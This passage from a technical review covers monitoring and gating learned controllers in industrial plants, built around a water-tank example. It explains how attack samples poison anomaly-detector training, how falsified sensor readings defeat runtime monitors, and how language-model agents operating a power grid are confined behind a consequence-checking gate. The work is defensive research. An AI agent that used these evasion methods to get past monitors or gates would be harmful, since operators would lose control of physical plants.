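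| AE | Error in reconstructing one sample | 86.7% | 30.2 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training sample | 84.8% | 64.8 |
| SVM | Boundary around the normal data | 81.4% | 6.8 |
| PCA | Error after reducing the readings to their main patterns | 81.3% | 4.5 |
| HBOS | Separate histogram for each sensor | 77.1% | 0.7 |
| CBLOF | Distance from clusters of normal data | 75.4% | 18.2 |
| IForest | Number of random splits needed to isolate it | 73.3% | 0.0 |
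| MCD | Distance from an average that excludes outliers | 72.6% | 12.6 |

The five detectors that scored highest when trained on clean data also lost the most when attack samples were mixed in. Random attack samples equal to 1% of the training set cut KNN's score from 84.8% to about 34% and LSTM-AE's from 88.1% to 44%. One per cent of a four-week recording is less than seven hours, so an attack that went unnoticed for one night could supply that much. Noise had little effect on any detector, although Ozbek and colleagues tested only one modest noise level.

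KNN and LOF are vulnerable to attack samples in the training data because they compare each reading with its nearest neighbours. A new attack that resembles one of those samples has a close neighbour, so it looks normal. PCA and HBOS summarise the whole training set, so a few attack samples affect them less. IForest's stability counts for less, because it missed 42% of the attack samples even when trained on clean data.

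The experiment probably exaggerates the damage to the neighbour-based detectors. For every detector except LSTM-AE, Ozbek and colleagues split the data at random, so readings taken seconds apart in the same attack could end up in both the contaminated training set and the test set. But the results may be too optimistic in another way, because the thresholds were set on clean data, and an owner who fails to notice an attack would probably set them on the contaminated data. For an owner who retrains often, PCA or SVM still looks like a safer choice than the detector that scores best when trained on clean data.

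### Detecting false feedback without a plant model

Monitoring is also harder if the controller has no model of the plant. A model-free controller learns how much reward each action tends to bring, but not how the plant will respond, so it cannot calculate the residuals described earlier. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies whether such a controller can detect that someone is replacing its sensor readings.

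The assumed plant has a finite number of states, and its controller has learned Q(x, u), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action u in state x. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor g, so later rewards count for less. The intruder has observed the plant for a limited time and sends readings that follow an imperfect estimate of how the plant behaves.

The check uses the Bellman equation. On average, Q(x, u) should equal the immediate reward plus g times the value of the next state. Suppose Q is 10, the reward is 1, g is 0.9 and the next states have an average value of 10. Then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which matches Q. If false readings make the average value of the next states appear to be 9, the total is 9.1 and the deviation is 0.9.

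The detector averages these deviations for each combination of state and action, and raises an alarm if the largest is more than (1 + g)e, where e is an upper limit on the error in Q. Rani and Franceschetti prove that it can guarantee detection without false alarms exactly when

Φ > 2(1 + g)e

Φ is the smallest deviation, across all states and actions, that the intruder's errors would cause if Q were perfect. With e = 0.1 in the example, Φ must be greater than 0.38, or twice that if the intruder falsifies the readings only half the time. The guarantee is only that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as observations continue, so it sets no deadline for an alarm.

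They also prove that, with any detector, the controller's learning time must grow at least in proportion to the time the intruder has spent observing. Their method achieves this proportional growth, but the required time also scales with (1 + g)² ÷ (1 − g)³. That factor is about 9 for g = 0.4, the value in their simulation of a random walk with 11 positions. For a controller that plans far ahead, with g = 0.99, it is almost 4 million.

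The proof covers a plant that stays the same after the controller has finished learning, and Rani and Franceschetti leave later drift to future work. If the tank's pump wears, the correct values of Q change and the error may exceed e, which could cause a false alarm. Setting e higher would allow for wear, but the detector could then miss smaller falsifications that it would otherwise be guaranteed to catch.

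### False-alarm limits that hold at any time

Ordinary statistical tests are also prone to false alarms when a monitor runs them continuously. A 5% false-alarm probability applies to a single test at a time chosen in advance. A monitor that repeats the test after every command has many chances to raise a false alarm, so the probability of at least one is much higher.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that avoids this problem. A barrier certificate is a function B of the plant's state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If B has these properties and starts at 0.01, the plant has at least a 99% chance of staying safe. When software learns B from data, B may rise on average in states the data did not cover, or after conditions change.

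The monitor works like a gambler who bets that B will rise:

1. It starts with a stake M of 1.
2. Before each step, it chooses a bet λ using only past changes in B.
3. It observes the change δ in B and multiplies M by 1 + λδ.
4. It raises an alarm if M reaches 1/α, where α is the chosen false-alarm probability.

If B does not rise on average, nobody can expect to profit from these bets. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that M ever reaches 1/α to α, no matter when the operator checks. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20.

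The simplest bet, λ = 1/B, makes M equal to the current value of B divided by its starting value. A certificate that starts at 0.01 would trigger an alarm at 0.2, but one that starts at 0.2 would have to reach 4, and the plant could become unsafe well before that. Cao and colleagues therefore adapt the bet to recent changes in B and stop betting while B is falling. On two simulated systems with invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for about 80% of starting states with adaptive bets and about 20% with the simple bet. With valid certificates, the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%.

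In another test, on a robot arm with deliberately introduced faults, stopping the arm when the monitor raised an alarm reduced the share of runs that left the safe area from 46% to 22%. A version of the monitor that needed less evidence early in the run reduced the share to 11%, but its guaranteed limit on false alarms rose from 10% to about 27%. Some faults pushed the arm out of the safe area before enough evidence had accumulated to trigger an alarm.

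The policy and the certificate must stay fixed within an episode, so Cao and colleagues update them only between episodes. The procedure therefore could not be applied to a controller that learned from every command. The tank's owner could treat each day as an episode and retrain only at midnight, when M would start again from 1. With α = 5% a day, this would allow an average of up to 18 false alarms a year. To keep the probability of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the owner could divide α by 365, but M would then have to reach 7,300 instead of 20.

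Retraining the certificate brings back the problem of the moving baseline. On one simulated system, 47% of runs raised an alarm, and retraining only the certificate reduced this to zero. None of those runs became unsafe, so the new certificate was probably better. But the fall in alarms alone would not show this, because a certificate that had stopped detecting a real hazard would also raise fewer alarms.

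### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to keep a frozen baseline alongside the rolling one. The monitor uses the rolling baseline for daily alarms and raises a separate alarm when the rolling baseline's average moves too far from the frozen one. With a limit of 3 points, the half-point weekly drift in pump speed would trigger this alarm in week 9. Someone must then decide whether the change is legitimate and, if so, replace the frozen baseline. If operators approve every change without checking it, the frozen baseline will drift too.

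The owner could also pull the rolling baseline towards the frozen one at each update. Hardt proves that a penalty on the size of a model's predictions can make retraining settle even when feedback is strong. If the tank's monitor applies a penalty of strength p to the distance from the frozen baseline of 60%, it divides that distance by 1 + p at each update. With p = 0.25, the rolling baseline, which would otherwise rise by half a percentage point a week, settles at 62%. However, the monitor raises more false alarms if the right speed has changed.

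Retraining only on reviewed data keeps known attacks out of the baseline, but a person has to review it. Weiß, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, tested a monitor for the software behind an automated parking system. A software update cut the monitor's F1 score from 0.69 to 0.52. An operator then started retraining on a mix of old and new data, which raised the score to 0.65 on the new data and kept it at 0.69 on the old.

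To reduce unnecessary alarms, Weiß and colleagues treat every flagged anomaly as a false alarm during retraining unless an expert confirms it. This would be dangerous in a plant that faces intruders, because an attack that nobody had time to review would train the monitor to ignore similar attacks. The tank's owner should leave unreviewed alarms out of the training data. Reviewing alarms would not be enough to stop the pump-speed drift, though, because the rolling baseline flags only about 52 of the 8,064 commands in four weeks. The reviewer also needs to see how the average has changed.

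Another option is to give each version of the policy its own baseline and load each version with its baseline. Because a version stays fixed until the next update, any change in its behaviour must come from its inputs or from interference, which makes slow drift within a version easier to investigate. But a new version has no history on the live plant. Engineers can run it on old readings, but those readings reflect the previous version's commands and may not include the states the new version will create. A simulator can supply the missing data, but only as accurately as it matches the plant. Engineers should also compare each version with the first one, since twenty successive changes of half a point may each look harmless but can add up to ten points.

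Monitoring the process instead of the policy avoids much of this work. The tank's level depends on the flows in and out, so a model of the tank does not go out of date when the controller is retrained. GeCo's results on SWaT support this approach. With a frozen reference, its process model still raised few false alarms, while the other four detectors flagged most normal operation. The owner must still recalibrate the model as the pump wears. A process monitor would miss the drift from 60% to 70%, because the water would move as the model predicted at every speed. To detect that change, the owner still needs a baseline for the policy.

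## Checking what a command would do before it is carried out

A residual reveals a problem only after the plant has begun to respond, and a baseline of past behaviour goes out of date when the controller changes. The tank's owner can avoid both problems by testing each command before it reaches the PLC. A gate in front of the PLC predicts the state the command would produce, compares it with a set of permitted states, and releases or refuses the command regardless of who sent it.

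Suppose the tank overflows at 4.5 metres and the owner permits levels from 2 to 4 metres. The gate predicts the level five minutes ahead, which is the interval between the learned controller's commands. With the pump off, opening the inlet valve would raise the level by half a metre in that time. If the level is 3.4 metres, the gate predicts 3.9 and allows the command. If it is 3.7 metres, the gate predicts 4.2 and blocks the command.

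### Limits, rate limits and interlocks

The simplest checks rely on an engineer having worked out in advance which commands could do harm, so they need no prediction when a command arrives. A fixed limit keeps a value within a set range, such as a setpoint between 2 and 4 metres. A rate limit restricts how much each command may change the value, for example to 0.2 metres. An interlock blocks a command while some condition holds. For example, it can block an order to start the outlet pump while the tank is nearly empty.

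Some commands are harmful only in a certain order or at a certain frequency, so a filter needs a record of recent commands to recognise them. Opening a circuit breaker once is routine, but *Domain Specific Stateful Filtering with Worst-Case* describes a test in which researchers rapidly opened and closed breakers until a diesel generator exploded. Another example is the electrical disconnector, a switch that nobody should move while current flows through it, because the arc can injure people nearby.

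Refusing a command can also cause harm. Suppose a tank is about to overflow and an operator orders a variable-speed pump to run at 95%, when the limit is 90%. A strict filter would leave the pump off, although running it at 90% would have prevented the overflow. McLaughlin's *Stateful Policy Enforcement for Control System Device Usage* describes C2, a policy checker designed to keep the plant safe when it denies a legitimate command that is slightly wrong. In tests on six representative control systems, C2 added less than 3.5% overhead and caused no new unsafe behaviour.

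An intruder who can replace the PLC's program doesn't need to send individual commands. *A Trusted Safety Verifier for Process Controller Code* (McLaughlin, Zonouz and colleagues, 2014) presents a small computer that sits between the network and the PLC and checks every new program before it can run. Engineers supply the safety rules, such as a maximum motor speed or a ban on two machines moving at once. The verifier groups together all inputs that produce the same kind of output, then searches the possible sequences of scans for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it shows the operators the sequence and the instructions responsible. The check took under three minutes on average and under six at worst, which is acceptable for a new program but far too slow for a command to a valve.

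### Predicting the effect on a power grid

Fixed rules work poorly for a power grid. When a line opens, its power shifts to other lines, so the safety of a command depends on the state of the whole grid. *Semantic Security Analysis of SCADA Networks to Detect Malicious Control Commands* proposed estimating each command's consequences from knowledge of both the network traffic and the grid. Lin, Slagell and colleagues (2016) developed the idea in *Runtime Semantic Security Analysis to Detect and Mitigate Control-Related Attacks* and tested it on simulated grids, where an attacker could overload a line by opening three others.

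Lin and colleagues' software decodes the traffic, picks out commands that would change something, and calculates the resulting power flows. The accurate method repeats its calculation until the answer settles, which is slow. A common linear approximation is faster, but its error can reach 35%. The software therefore uses the accurate method, but starts from the latest known state of the grid and limits the number of repetitions. On a grid with 2,736 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect), the analysis took 200 milliseconds, with about 0.78% false positives and 0.01% false negatives.

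The software examines the traffic without blocking it, so a breaker may already be open when the alarm comes. Lin and colleagues propose reconnecting the lines with the automatic reclosing function that protective relays already have.

Their calculation also covers only the state the grid settles into. In *Impact of Malicious SCADA Commands on Power Grids' Dynamic Responses*, Lin, Kalbarczyk and Iyer identified several cases in which that final state looked harmless but the grid oscillated outside its permitted range before reaching it. A gate therefore has to check how the grid behaves before it settles as well as the final state.

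### Shields and the Simplex arrangement

A shield replaces an unacceptable command with an acceptable one. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, use the nearest one:

a_safe = the action a′ in A_safe that minimises ‖a′ − a‖

Here a is the proposed action and A_safe is the set of safe actions. If the learned controller proposes a setpoint of 4.3 metres and the limit is 4 metres, the shield sends 4 metres. This substitute may perform worse than a command the controller would have produced if it had accounted for the limit.

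The Simplex arrangement, which dates from the late 1990s, monitors the state of the plant instead of individual commands. When the state gets too close to danger, a monitor hands control to a fallback controller. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, describes the arrangement with three sets of states, one inside another. For the tank with the pump off, they could be:

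| Set | Meaning | Level in the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The plant is not suffering harm | Up to 4.5 metres |
| Recoverable | The fallback controller can still keep the plant safe | Up to 4.3 metres |
| Trigger | The learned controller may stay in control | Up to 4.2 metres |

These figures are based on a fallback controller that needs two minutes to close the inlet valve, during which the level could rise by another 0.2 metres. The monitor reads the level once a minute, so the trigger must be a further 0.1 metres lower. A monitor that triggered only at 4.4 metres would act while the tank was still safe but too late to prevent an overflow. According to Al-Eryani, engineers often mistakenly treat the safe and recoverable sets as the same.

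The main advantage is that engineers do not have to prove anything about the learned controller. They verify only the fallback controller and the switching rule, and that verification remains valid when the owner retrains the learned controller. The Darmstadt heating network used a simple version that switched to rule-based control when the buffer tank's temperature left its range.

### Google's cooling controller and later systems

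Google combined several of these checks in an early deployment. In 2016 it had an AI system that recommended ways to save energy on data-centre cooling, but operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the version that controlled the cooling directly:

1. Every five minutes, the system sends a snapshot from thousands of sensors to the cloud.
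2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence or that would break the operators' safety constraints, then picks the one that should use least energy.
4. The local control system at the data centre checks that action against its own constraints before carrying it out.

Operators can leave AI mode at any time, which returns the cooling system to its ordinary rules. If the AI breaks a safety constraint, the system automatically and smoothly switches to a neutral state.

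Gamble and Gao report that energy savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months, even though Google had restricted the controller to a narrow operating range. They do not report how often the local system rejected an action, which would have shown how much the second check contributed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning because it may have used predictive control instead, but the same checks would work with either method.

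More detail is available about a successor that DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane tested at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report energy savings of about 9% and 13% in tests that each lasted three months. The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings. Every five minutes, it generated up to 100,000 actions that met the first group of constraints, then kept only those for which

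μ + ασ ≤ u

Here μ is the predicted reading, σ is the disagreement among several neural networks, u is the limit, and α sets how cautious the check is. The predicted reading therefore had to be further from the limit when the networks disagreed more about an action's effect.

Writing the constraints was difficult. Facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to list every rule in mathematical form. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action. At other times, they ruled out actions that the existing rule-based controller was taking safely. Luo and colleagues had to work through these cases with Trane and relax some of the constraints.

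A more worrying fault was that the early prediction model ignored the proposed action. The old controller had often used the same settings, so the model learned to predict future readings from the state of the building alone. Its predictions fitted the historical data well, but it was useless for checking consequences because it would predict the same result for a safe action and a dangerous one. Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one action at a time and comparing the model's response with what engineers expected. The tank's owner should run the same test on any learned model used in a gate.

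The networks that chose the actions also predicted whether those actions would break a constraint, so one error could affect both the choice and the prediction. The building's management system provided a more independent check because it had its own safety rules, and it could modify an action before passing it to the equipment.

Work since then has mostly supported checking actions after the controller proposes them. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites a study in which training the controller to imitate existing control and then correcting its proposed actions reduced temperature violations far more than adding penalties to its reward. More systems have also been used in real buildings. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) mentions one from TELUS and the Vector Institute for buildings across Canada, and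 *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21% at a production data centre.

Zhang and colleagues test candidate actions in a digital twin, a simulation that live sensor data keeps up to date. The twin's software adjusts unsafe actions to bring them within safe limits and picks the best candidate, which an expert can then review. In their case study, they trained and tested the controllers on the twin of a real data centre, so the results show performance only in simulation. There, the method saved 4.09% of the energy and never broke the temperature or humidity limits. The twin's average error on six important quantities was between 0.5% and 2.9%, but those comparisons used historical data, so they may not show how accurate the twin is for actions that the old controller never took.

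An owner can get some evidence from the real plant before handing over control. *LC-Opt* (2025) recommends a "shadow mode", in which the learned controller receives live readings and its software logs its decisions without carrying them out. This shows what the controller would do and how often a gate would block its commands, but not how the plant would respond, because the old controller is still running it.

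### TwinGridShield

TwinGridShield applies a consequence check to language-model agents that operate a power grid. The agent has no direct access to the equipment and can only propose a command to a gate. If x is the current state of the grid, a is the command and f̂ is the model that predicts the next state, the release rule is:

G(x, a) = 1 if a is well formed and f̂(x, a) ∈ S; otherwise G(x, a) = 0

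The gate releases the command only if G = 1. The safe set S contains the states in which the grid remains connected, every line and generator is within its limits, and the amount of disconnected load stays within set limits, including one for critical customers. If the gate blocks a command, it lists the limits that the command would break and passes the decision to a person or a separately certified controller.

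Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside S, under three assumptions:

1. Every command to the equipment goes through the gate.
2. The equipment carries out only the commands that the gate releases.
3. The model exactly predicts every quantity that defines S.

The tests used a standard model grid with 14 buses, five generators and 20 lines. It had no suitable line ratings (the most power each line can safely carry), so Rafy set each one to 1.35 times the line's normal flow or 25 megawatts, whichever was larger. Rafy ran 1,000 trials, half of them under a simulated attack. A random program, not a language model, stood in for the agent. Rafy configured it to propose an unsafe command 84% of the time under attack, so that figure is not evidence of how easily an attacker could mislead a real agent.

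In the 500 attack trials, the program proposed 421 unsafe commands. The table shows how many of them each defence released.

| Defence | Unsafe commands released |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Check of the command's format | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The gate also released every safe command, and 95% of its decisions took less than half a millisecond. But Rafy used the same model and limits both to label commands as unsafe and to decide which ones to release, so a correct program was bound to make no errors, and the result confirms that the software follows its rule.

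A second experiment is more informative because it tested the gate with an inaccurate model. Rafy changed either the true loads or the true line ratings without updating the gate, then measured the share of unsafe commands the gate released.

| Size of error | Loads differ from the model in either direction, up to this amount | All line ratings are below the model by this amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
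| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Load errors did less damage than rating errors because they partly cancelled out, with some too high and others too low. The rating errors all made the grid look stronger than it was. For example, if a line is rated at 100 megawatts in the model but can carry only 80, the gate will release a command that puts 90 megawatts through the line.

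An owner who suspects an error of this size could set the gate to use 80% of each modelled rating. This would prevent the unsafe releases in the ratings experiment, but the gate would also refuse safe commands whenever the original ratings were right. Rafy's model also leaves out voltage limits and temporary oscillations like those Lin, Kalbarczyk and Iyer found.

### Monitoring when the measurements may be false

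Even an accurate model gives the wrong answer if it starts from false readings. McLaughlin and colleagues say their verifier cannot defend against forged sensor data, and Lin and colleagues assume that the sensors themselves are trustworthy. Al-Eryani calculates how many false measurements a Simplex monitor can tolerate.

The attacker can falsify up to q measurement channels in any way and can also influence the learned controller. The monitor hands control to the fallback controller only when the plant has left the trigger set. Al-Eryani proves that, without sensor noise, this monitor can guarantee safety if and only if, after any 2q channels are removed, the remaining ones still determine whether the plant is safe. The proof that this condition is necessary also assumes that the learned controller can drive the plant into the states that the false readings hide.

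The tank shows why the condition uses 2q rather than q. Suppose it has two level sensors and the attacker can falsify one, so q = 1. One sensor reads 3.0 metres and the other 4.4. Either could be false, so the monitor cannot determine whether the tank is about to overflow. The condition fails because removing 2q = 2 sensors leaves none. With three sensors, the two genuine readings agree, so the monitor can identify the false one.

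If the condition fails, the monitor has to give up some safety or some use of the learned controller. A cautious monitor can switch to the fallback controller whenever any state consistent with the readings is outside the trigger set. It would switch with readings of 3.0 and 4.4 metres. It would never miss a real danger, but an attacker could trigger the fallback at any time by falsifying one sensor.

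In Al-Eryani's simulation, a monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation of the readings never switched, and the plant reached almost 53 times its safety limit. A cautious monitor switched at step 13, and the plant peaked at 58% of the limit. Sensor noise makes the condition stricter, because the remaining readings must then be accurate enough to distinguish normal operation from the trigger level.

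The monitor needs only the part of the state that matters for safety. If it can determine the tank's level, for instance, it does not need the pump's speed. Sensors that the attacker cannot reach help even more. In a simulated mobile network with six untrusted channels, the monitor could tolerate false readings on one channel when it had two trusted counters, and on all six when it had three. For the tank, one accurate level sensor wired directly to the monitor might help more than several on the plant network.

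Trusted sensors don't help if the fallback controller is too weak. When an attacker created real extra traffic in the simulated network, the readings were true and the monitor correctly switched to the fallback controller, which coped with two extra sessions per period but not with five. Similarly, closing a tank's inlet valve would not prevent an overflow if someone were filling the tank through another pipe.

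The proof also applies to a monitor that reads only messages from AI agents. Al-Eryani tested one that scored five agents on how well their reports agreed. Every agent reported accurately on the false readings it received, so the scores stayed fairly high while the system became unsafe. An owner who has several language-model agents check one another still needs a measurement that the attacker cannot influence.

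These results come from a linear model of a mobile network, mostly with six cells, and assume that the attacker always falsifies the same channels. The attack also requires an accurate model of the controlled system. When the attacker's model was wrong by 1%, the false readings became detectable in 92% of random trials. Industrial plants should also need enough independent measurements, but the number of trusted sensors has to be calculated for each plant.

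### Whether source checks are still necessary

The tank's owner still needs source checks, even though a consequence check works regardless of who sent the command.

Rafy's second assumption is that the equipment carries out only commands the gate has released, but the tank's PLC accepts commands from any device that can reach it. A laptop plugged in beside the PLC could bypass the gate. To prevent this, the PLC or a device directly in front of it needs a source check that can distinguish the gate's commands from all others.

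Source checks also limit how many attempts an intruder gets. When the true line ratings in Rafy's experiment were 20% below the modelled ones, the gate released about 30% of unsafe commands. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, an intruder would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Real attempts would not be independent, but someone who can keep trying has a good chance of finding an error in the model. Blocking unknown senders, or raising an alarm after the first refusal, reduces that chance.

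A harmless command can be unauthorised, as when an intruder opens a breaker without disrupting the grid. Rafy acknowledges that checking a command's consequences cannot determine whether its purpose is legitimate.

Finally, harm can build up over many steps that each look acceptable. With a rate limit of 0.2 metres per command, five commands can raise the tank's setpoint from 3 to 4 metres, and without a minimum interval between commands, this could take a few seconds. A controller could also wear out the pump by starting it every ten minutes, even while keeping the water at a safe level. If the manufacturer allows four starts an hour, the gate can count recent starts as part of the plant's state and refuse a fifth within the hour. Luo and colleagues used a similar rule to stop the cooling machines from switching on and off more than once every two hours. Engineers have to anticipate each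 kind of harm before they can write such a rule.

A short prediction can also miss a problem that is already unavoidable. Suppose the learned controller lets the tank fall to 2.1 metres just before the morning peak. The level is still within the permitted range, and every command that led to it passed the gate. The town then starts using 3 cubic metres of water a minute, while the inlet supplies only 2 even with its valve fully open. The level falls by 0.05 metres a minute, reaching the 2-metre limit after two minutes and emptying the tank after 42. To prevent this, the gate would have to check whether the fallback controller could keep the town supplied throughout the peak. That check requires a reliable forecast of demand as well as a model of the tank.

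## Approvals that expire before the command takes effect

A gate can check a command correctly and still let it do harm, because the plant keeps changing until the PLC acts. Suppose the owner lets the learned controller propose restarts of the tank's outlet pump, which a shift supervisor must confirm. While the supervisor is reading a request, an operator pauses the pump to clear a blocked strainer. Unaware of this, the supervisor confirms the restart, and the pump starts with the operator's hands in the strainer. The command came from an approved source, and its predicted effect on the water level was harmless.

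D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, call this problem the execution gap. They separate five instants, which for the pump could be:

| Instant | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 10:00:00.000 | The learned controller reads the plant's state and proposes the restart |
| First check | 10:00:01.000 | The gate checks the source, the limits and the predicted level |
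| Last check | 10:00:20.000 | The supervisor has confirmed, and the gate checks again |
| Release | 10:00:20.002 | The gate sends the command |
| Effect | 10:00:20.030 | The PLC starts the pump |

If the operator pauses the pump at 10:00:10, the last check can detect it. That check will miss a pause at 10:00:20.010, even though the pump has not started yet. Authority can also lapse between the last check and the pump starting, for example if the supervisor withdraws the approval or the plant switches to manual mode. In these cases a person changes who has authority, but a controller's own commands can change it too.

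### Time limits

Power companies already refuse late commands. Svenska kraftnät's *Protocol Implementation Document IEC 60870-5-104 Ed.2* (2022) requires each substation on Sweden's national grid to check the time tag on every command and ignore any command older than a set limit, which is 30 seconds by default. Some commands need two messages, one to select the equipment and one to operate it, and the selection lapses after 20 seconds. WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model* describes a similar two-step procedure in another power-industry standard, where selecting the equipment also reserves it for the machine that selected it.

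A 30-second limit would not stop the pump, because the restart is only 20 seconds old. A 10-second limit would, but it would also block every restart that the supervisor took 15 seconds to confirm.

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, tested a time limit on approvals that adapts to the state of the plant. They calculate it by dividing the distance from a safety limit by the recent rate of change. If a tank's level is 3.4 metres, the safety limit is 4 metres and the level is rising by 0.1 metres a minute, an approval lasts six minutes. They count this time from the sensor reading behind the decision, because a new command can be based on an old reading.

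The simulations covered five self-adjusting computer systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. After a delay of eight control steps, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals that were initially correct had become wrong. The adaptive limit reduced this to between 0% and 1.8%. Its effect on performance was measured only on the sensor network, where it did not reduce performance but a fixed deadline did. However, the adaptive limit would not have helped the operator at the strainer, because recent water levels do not predict that someone will pause the pump.

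### Commands that carry their assumptions

In D'Agati and colleagues' system, each command carries the time of the decision, how long the command stays valid, and the conditions it depends on. The pump restart might be valid for 30 seconds, provided nobody has paused the pump and the level is above 2.5 metres. Software called XAIR checks these conditions when the command arrives and again just before release. If a condition has failed, or XAIR cannot read the plant's state, it withholds the command.

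The first experiment paused a simulated production line after a restart command had been prepared. Releasing commands immediately let every obsolete restart through, as did checking only their age. XAIR let none through and blocked no valid restarts.

This protection depends on a complete list of conditions. When the sender left out the condition about the pause, XAIR released the restart after every pause. The owner can prevent this by giving each type of command conditions that the sender cannot remove.

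### Where the last check runs

XAIR checks a copy of the plant's state in a database, while the controller holds the original. The time between the last check and the release of the command was 1 to 2 milliseconds on the main testbed and about 4 milliseconds on small embedded boards. The copy also lagged behind the controller, which lengthened the unprotected interval.

D'Agati and colleagues paused the line at different times after submitting a restart to find out when the check could miss a pause. The controller was emulated in software and ran a scan every 10 milliseconds.

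| Testbed | Time to open a connection | Pauses that escaped at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Containers on one server | 1.2 ms | 6 to 16 ms after submission |
| Raspberry Pi and Apple computer on local Wi-Fi | 6.6 ms | 20 to 40 ms after submission |
| Server and Apple computer on a wide-area link | 62 ms | 160 to at least 200 ms after submission |

Parts of the study also ran on a single server without containers, on reserved server cores, and on two embedded boards. In a separate test with OpenPLC, an open-source software PLC, about one in six unprotected restarts took effect on a paused line.

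A faster network shortens the interval between the last check and the equipment starting, but doesn't remove it. To remove it, the controller has to make that check in the same scan that starts the equipment. It can use an interlock, which tests whether the line is paused at that moment, or a version-conditional command. For the second method, the controller keeps a version number and raises it whenever someone pauses or resumes the line. The command carries the number that was current when it was approved, and the controller executes the command only if the two numbers match.

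Suppose the version number for the tank's pump is 41 when XAIR checks the restart. The operator then pauses the pump and resumes it, and each action raises the number by one, to 43. An interlock would allow the restart because the pump is no longer paused, but the version check would refuse it because the number has changed. The refusal may be unnecessary, but the operator may also have left the strainer out, which the supervisor did not consider when confirming the restart.

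The table shows the results on the container testbed.

| Check in the controller | Restarts while the line was paused | Restarts after the pause had ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Interlock | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Version number | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

Every valid restart still went through. D'Agati and colleagues point out that the zero counts follow from the design, so these counts confirm only that the software works. The other counts depend on when the researchers scheduled the pauses and are not estimates of how often a real plant would have this problem. The more useful findings are the length of the unprotected interval and the interlock's failure to detect a pause that has ended.

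None of the tests used a physical PLC with wired equipment. A real installation would also have to ensure that version numbers never repeat. The OpenPLC program restarted its numbering at zero after a reboot and reused numbers after about five and a half minutes, so a command that had waited an hour could match by coincidence.

The PLC can protect only the state it holds. If the restart also depends on a work order in the maintenance system, the PLC has at best a copy of that order, and the original can still change between the check and the restart. A version number also doesn't identify the sender. On the tank plant's unauthenticated network, a laptop could read the current number from the PLC and attach it to an unauthorised command.

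### One version number for the whole plant

The simplest design has a single version number that rises whenever anything in the plant changes. It blocks many valid commands, because an unrelated sensor reading is enough to raise the number. If changes arrive at random, the probability of wrongly refusing a command is

1 − e^(−λΔ)

Here λ is the number of changes per second and Δ is the time in seconds between the two readings of the version number. With 20 changes a second and a gap of 5 milliseconds, λΔ is 0.1 and the probability is about 10%. On the container testbed, D'Agati and colleagues measured 12% at 20 changes a second and 64% at 100. The embedded boards were slower, which made the gap longer. At 100 changes a second, they refused 95% to 99% of valid commands.

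Approvals that wait for a person would fail much more often. The pump restart waits 19 seconds between its two checks. Even with only one change a second on average, the chance that nothing changes in that time is e^(−19), or about one in 180 million, so the gate would block practically every restart.

One remedy is to count only changes in the values that the command depends on. This works for a pause, but not for a reading that constantly changes, such as the tank's level. In a test with recorded hydraulic pressures, this remedy refused 37% of valid commands even though the pressure never crossed the relevant threshold. Counting only when a condition becomes true or false refused no valid commands in the same test, but it requires the database to re-evaluate the conditions at each update. With 10,000 conditions, the database could apply only about 5 to 11 updates a second, too few to keep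 up with the plant.

The same choice arises inside the controller. D'Agati and colleagues gave the controller three other variables that each changed 20 times a second. When one version number covered everything, 37% of valid commands never ran, and at 100 changes a second no valid commands ran. The controller refused no valid commands when the version number covered only the pause.

### Approvals that someone withdraws

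The plant's version number does not change when the supervisor withdraws an approval. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, addresses this problem for language-model agents with a rule called commit-time authorisation. In the same indivisible step as the change itself, the service that makes the change must confirm that it has a complete and current justification. Applied to the pump, the justification has five parts:

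| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Live grant | The supervisor has not withdrawn the approval |
| Current premises | The pump's version number is still 41 |
| Completed dependencies | The maintenance crew has signed off its work |
| Exact binding | The approval names this pump and this speed |
| Eligible path | Nobody has cancelled the agent's task |

All five parts must belong to the same approval. Suppose the supervisor approves a restart at version 41, approves another at version 43, and then withdraws the second. A gate that checked each part separately could combine the first approval, which is still live, with the second's version number, which is still current, and release a restart that no live approval covers.

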